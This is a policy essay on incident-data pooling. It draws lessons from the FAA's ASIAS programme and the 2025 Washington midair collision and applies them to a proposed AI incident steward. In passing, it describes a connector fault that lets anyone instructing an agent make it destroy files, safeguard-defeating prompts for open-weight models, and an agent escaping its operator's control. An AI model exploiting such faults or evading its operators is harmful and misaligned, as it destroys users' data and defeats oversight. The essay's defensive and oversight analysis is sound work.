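### Who can make a fix happen

In aviation, specific bodies are already responsible for most of these steps. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint government and industry body, works out a remedy for the findings that reach it, and ASIAS then monitors whether the remedy works, as the FAA (2020) told Congress. Many of the people who agree on a measure work for the organisations that will carry it out.

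CAST's measures are voluntary, but the FAA can impose its own. After the Washington collision, the FAA restricted the airspace at once, and about six weeks later it removed the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport from its charts.

If the connector's maker refused to fix the fault, an AI steward could only warn customers and publish what it knew. The EU AI Office supervises model developers, not makers of file connectors, and the export controls that the US government used against Anthropic are poorly suited to correcting a single permission.

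Frontier Model Forum members can exchange findings under an agreement, but the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called the details of how they implement and use it "unclear". The Forum's later account gives no figures for fixes. Under SAFE's draft, members would at least be asked for updates on fixes.

A steward could start much smaller than CAST, by keeping a public list of its recommendations and recording whether each tool maker or developer had accepted, rejected or completed them. The list would not compel anyone to act, but a hospital choosing between two connectors could see which maker had not fixed a known fault.

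### What FAA inspectors could not see

The FAA kept most of the inspectors who oversee airlines from seeing the confidential data in ASIAS. In its 2013 audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General counted only about 70 FAA accounts with access, mainly for people who worked with CAST or ran the programme. A few inspectors joined studies under strict non-disclosure rules, and some airlines chose to show their own data to inspectors.

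The auditors surveyed 893 inspectors and analysts, and 475 replied. Of the 292 who knew something about ASIAS, 216 (74%) said that access to national trends would improve oversight. Those 216 are less than half of everyone who replied, because many had never heard of the system. Inspectors might also be expected to favour having more information, but their reason was sensible. They could use a problem at one airline to decide what to check at another that flies the same aircraft.

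The audit gives the example of Colgan Air, which lost an aircraft in a crash in 2009. Colgan had no fully working flight-data programme of its own, and the NTSB thought other airlines' information about that type of aircraft might have helped it.

The FAA replied that ASIAS depends on airlines volunteering sensitive data, and that it had never intended the data for surveillance. The Washington Times (2013) reported the argument more bluntly, saying the agency needed secrecy to get airlines to hand anything over. This is a good argument for keeping raw records from inspectors, but a much weaker one for withholding what the auditors asked for, which was national trends with the airlines' identities removed. The FAA accepted the recommendation, but it had already promised such trends for 2010 and then postponed them to 2015.

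In a follow-up audit in March 2021, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that inspectors were receiving some ASIAS information but still could not see the national trends. The FAA again agreed to make improvements.

Before it collects any data, an AI steward should settle what it can tell regulators. Its contracts could let it report that a connector had deleted files at three companies, without naming the companies. Contributors may accept this more readily at the start than after years of complete secrecy.

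### The data before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing everyone on both aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the collision happened partly because the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and had failed to review the available data or act on recommendations.

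After the accident, ASIAS analysts examined 944,179 airline operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. They found 15,214 events in which an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, the two were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. The larger figure includes many encounters that were probably under control, because pilots there often kept clear of each other by sight, which the radar data do not show.

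Before the accident, ASIAS had identified some risk near bridges north and south of the airport, using data from the alarms that tell airline pilots to climb or descend. The alarm system gives no such instructions close to the ground, so the data did not cover the last part of the approach. Radar data could have filled the gap. ASIAS had access to them but did not actively monitor them, as Homendy told Congress.

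Airliners near the airport received 13.9 of these alarms per 10,000 flights, so comparing that rate with the national average of 21.7 would have been falsely reassuring. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, adds that close encounters had no standard definition and that the first estimates ASIAS gave investigators conflicted with later ones.

PSA belonged to ASIAS, but it could not see the radar data and waited three to six months for results from the flight data it had supplied. The Army did not take part. The FAA's air traffic organisation had more data than either and also missed the danger.

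Investigators had the advantage of knowing where to look, as did the airport's own controllers. After a near-collision in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or removing the route, but their managers never adopted the idea. The group also asked to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used "hotspots" only for movements on the ground. Because the controllers had already identified the danger, a better algorithm for detecting it would not have changed those decisions.

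### Whether ASIAS made flying safer

The FAA report quotes endorsements from two participants in ASIAS. Elaine Chao, a former transportation secretary, credited CAST and ASIAS with "a remarkable safety record", and an American Airlines safety director called ASIAS "a game changer". Neither endorsement includes an estimate of how many accidents the pool prevented.

The founder of the AI Incident Database makes a broader claim, that air travel became safe because the industry learned from every failure. That fairly describes accident investigation, which is much older than ASIAS. Aviation Week's *Report Identifies U.S. Air Traffic System Improvement Opportunities* calls CAST the main reason for the fall in airline fatality risk since the mid-1990s, and most of that fall came before ASIAS began in 2007.

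Other things changed after 2007. The Colgan crash led the FAA to press for better pilot training and Congress to pass a safety law. More airlines began analysing their own flight data, which can make an airline safer even if it shares none of it.

Crashes are also too rare to measure the pool's effect directly. Suppose US airlines would average five fatal crashes a decade without the pool, and the pool prevents half of them. The expected number would fall to 2.5, but even if the pool did nothing, there would be a 12% chance of two or fewer crashes in a decade. There is no comparison group either, since almost every large US airline has joined.

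In a 2013 audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that five of the 76 safety enhancements CAST had identified since 2007 came from confidential ASIAS data. The FAA credited ASIAS with 16 major initiatives, but that figure may include measures based on public data. By either count, most of CAST's work in those years came from other sources. The FAA had requested $15 million for ASIAS for 2014, according to The Washington Times, so preventing a single crash could have justified several years of spending.

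ASIAS has probably prevented some accidents, but nobody has shown how many. The most convincing evidence that a fix worked would be a drop in the hazard it targeted. If terrain alarms fell at airports that changed their approaches and stayed level elsewhere, the change probably worked. An AI steward could collect such evidence from the start by recording when each company installed the repaired connector and comparing those that installed it early with those that installed it late.

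### What to publish

In CircleID, Accascina proposes "reports confidential, lessons public" as the default. Exceptions should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. A company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it could not decide alone whether publication was safe. Accascina worries that SAFE's draft, which makes publication subject to safety considerations, would let companies treat embarrassment as a safety risk. NASA's reporting system for pilots already works the way Accascina wants, since anyone can read its bulletins and search its database of anonymized reports.

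However, if the steward published the connector fault before it was repaired, anyone able to give instructions to one of these agents would know how to make it destroy files. Contributors might also leave. Readers who learned that an accountancy firm, a travel agency and a clinic had lost files might be able to identify the three organizations, and the next company with a fault might not report it. The Frontier Model Forum stresses notifying "the right sets of actors", which suggests a targeted warning more than a public notice.

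Both concerns are mostly about timing and detail. The steward could privately tell users of the connector to switch the permission off, then publish the lesson once the maker had repaired the fault or after 90 days, whichever came first. The published version would leave out the industries and the exact instructions. The deadline would give the maker a reason to hurry, because the lesson would be published even if the fault had not been repaired.

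Some weaknesses cannot be fixed. If a prompt defeats the safeguards of an open-weight model, for example, the developer cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. The steward might have to withhold the prompt indefinitely, but it could still publish the type of weakness and ways to limit the damage. Someone other than the developer should review the decision to withhold the prompt every six months or so.

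Accascina's default seems right for most findings. Secrecy has drawbacks too, and after the Washington collision the NTSB asked the FAA for a public database of close encounters and their locations.

### Whether contributors are candid

A company could join the pool, enjoy its benchmarks and leave out its worst sessions. The steward has three main ways to check.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
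|---|---|---|
| Audit of the company's systems | Missing sessions and wrong task counts | Events that the company never logged |
| Planted test cases | Failures that the company overlooks or withholds | Kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant |
| Matching against outside reports | Known failures that are absent from the company's records | Failures that no outsider noticed |

An auditor can compare the number of sessions in the pool with the company's computing bills and draw its own random sample. Even preparing for an outside review can help. While preparing for one, Anthropic's staff found the transcripts that their first search had missed.

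To plant test cases, the steward could, if the contract permits it, pose as an ordinary customer of the travel agency and get its AI agent to delete 20 dummy files. If the agency's detector caught 90% of failures in the steward's shared test set, about 18 of the 20 deletions should appear in the agency's records. If only ten appear, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because at a 90% detection rate the chance of ten or fewer is below one in 100,000. The agency may be hiding failures, or its detector may do worse on real sessions than on the test set. Auditors could find out which.

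Outside reports allow a rough estimate of what is missing. Suppose the agency reported 24 of the 40 deletions, and the connector's help desk separately received complaints about eight deletions by the agency's agent. If six of those eight are among the 24, the agency seems to be reporting about 75% of its cases:

Estimated total = 24 ÷ (6 ÷ 8) = 32

With so few complaints, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. The method also assumes that the deletions people complain about are as likely to be in the agency's records as any others. They are probably more likely to be there, so 32 may be too low.

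The Washington investigation shows how useful matching can be. The Army's safety database contained no near misses near the airport. But according to the NTSB, 13 months of radar data showed that 260 of the 523 flights along the part of the route where the collision happened exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The FAA's automated system produced 874 reports of potentially risky encounters in the area over three years. Its reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period. The evidence doesn't point to deliberate concealment in either case, and a steward should expect unintentional gaps to be at least as common as deliberate ones.

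For AI, an outside report might come from a victim. On the day Hugging Face disclosed its breach, a steward could have asked every developer to search for matching activity.

Matching is probably the best first check because it is inexpensive and the company does not control the evidence. The steward could then send auditors to the companies with the largest gaps. As a financial incentive, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. A steward would need to define good faith clearly, or a company that reported many failures might lose its deposit while one that reported few got its deposit back.

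### Investigation and follow-up

In September 2026, GovAI made seven recommendations to policymakers about incidents at frontier developers. A voluntary pool could carry out some of them by contract, but only for companies that joined.

| GovAI's recommendation | Could a voluntary pool do it? |
|---|---|
| Make reports of near misses mandatory | It could collect them from contributors |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Yes, if contributors agree to include those records |
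| Require independent investigation of serious events | Only with the company's consent |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Partly, through shared identifiers |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Yes, for contributors |
| Try out safe harbours | No, governments would have to grant them |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share lessons | It could check and share, but not compel a repair |

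Preserving data is the most useful of these for a pool to adopt early. It places a relatively small burden on contributors, and without it there may be nothing to examine in the later steps. Shared identifiers might have helped Hugging Face trace its attackers, but an agent that escapes its operator's control may not keep its identifier.

Independent investigation is much harder to arrange by agreement. If the clinic's lost files had led to a patient's death, investigators would want the connector maker's internal messages and the developer's test results as well as the clinic's traces. Any of the three could refuse or set conditions, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. A steward might also have to investigate its own failure to notice the pattern. The NTSB could criticise the handling of ASIAS data partly because it does not run ASIAS, though even its investigators received only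 de-identified summaries of the confidential reports.

An independent investigator needs others to act on its recommendations. The NTSB issued 50 new recommendations after the Washington collision, and it listed the FAA's failure to carry out earlier ones among the contributing factors. A voluntary pool has a similar weakness, because its harshest penalty for a contributor that ignores a dangerous fault is expulsion, and the steward would then stop receiving the records that show whether the fault is still there.
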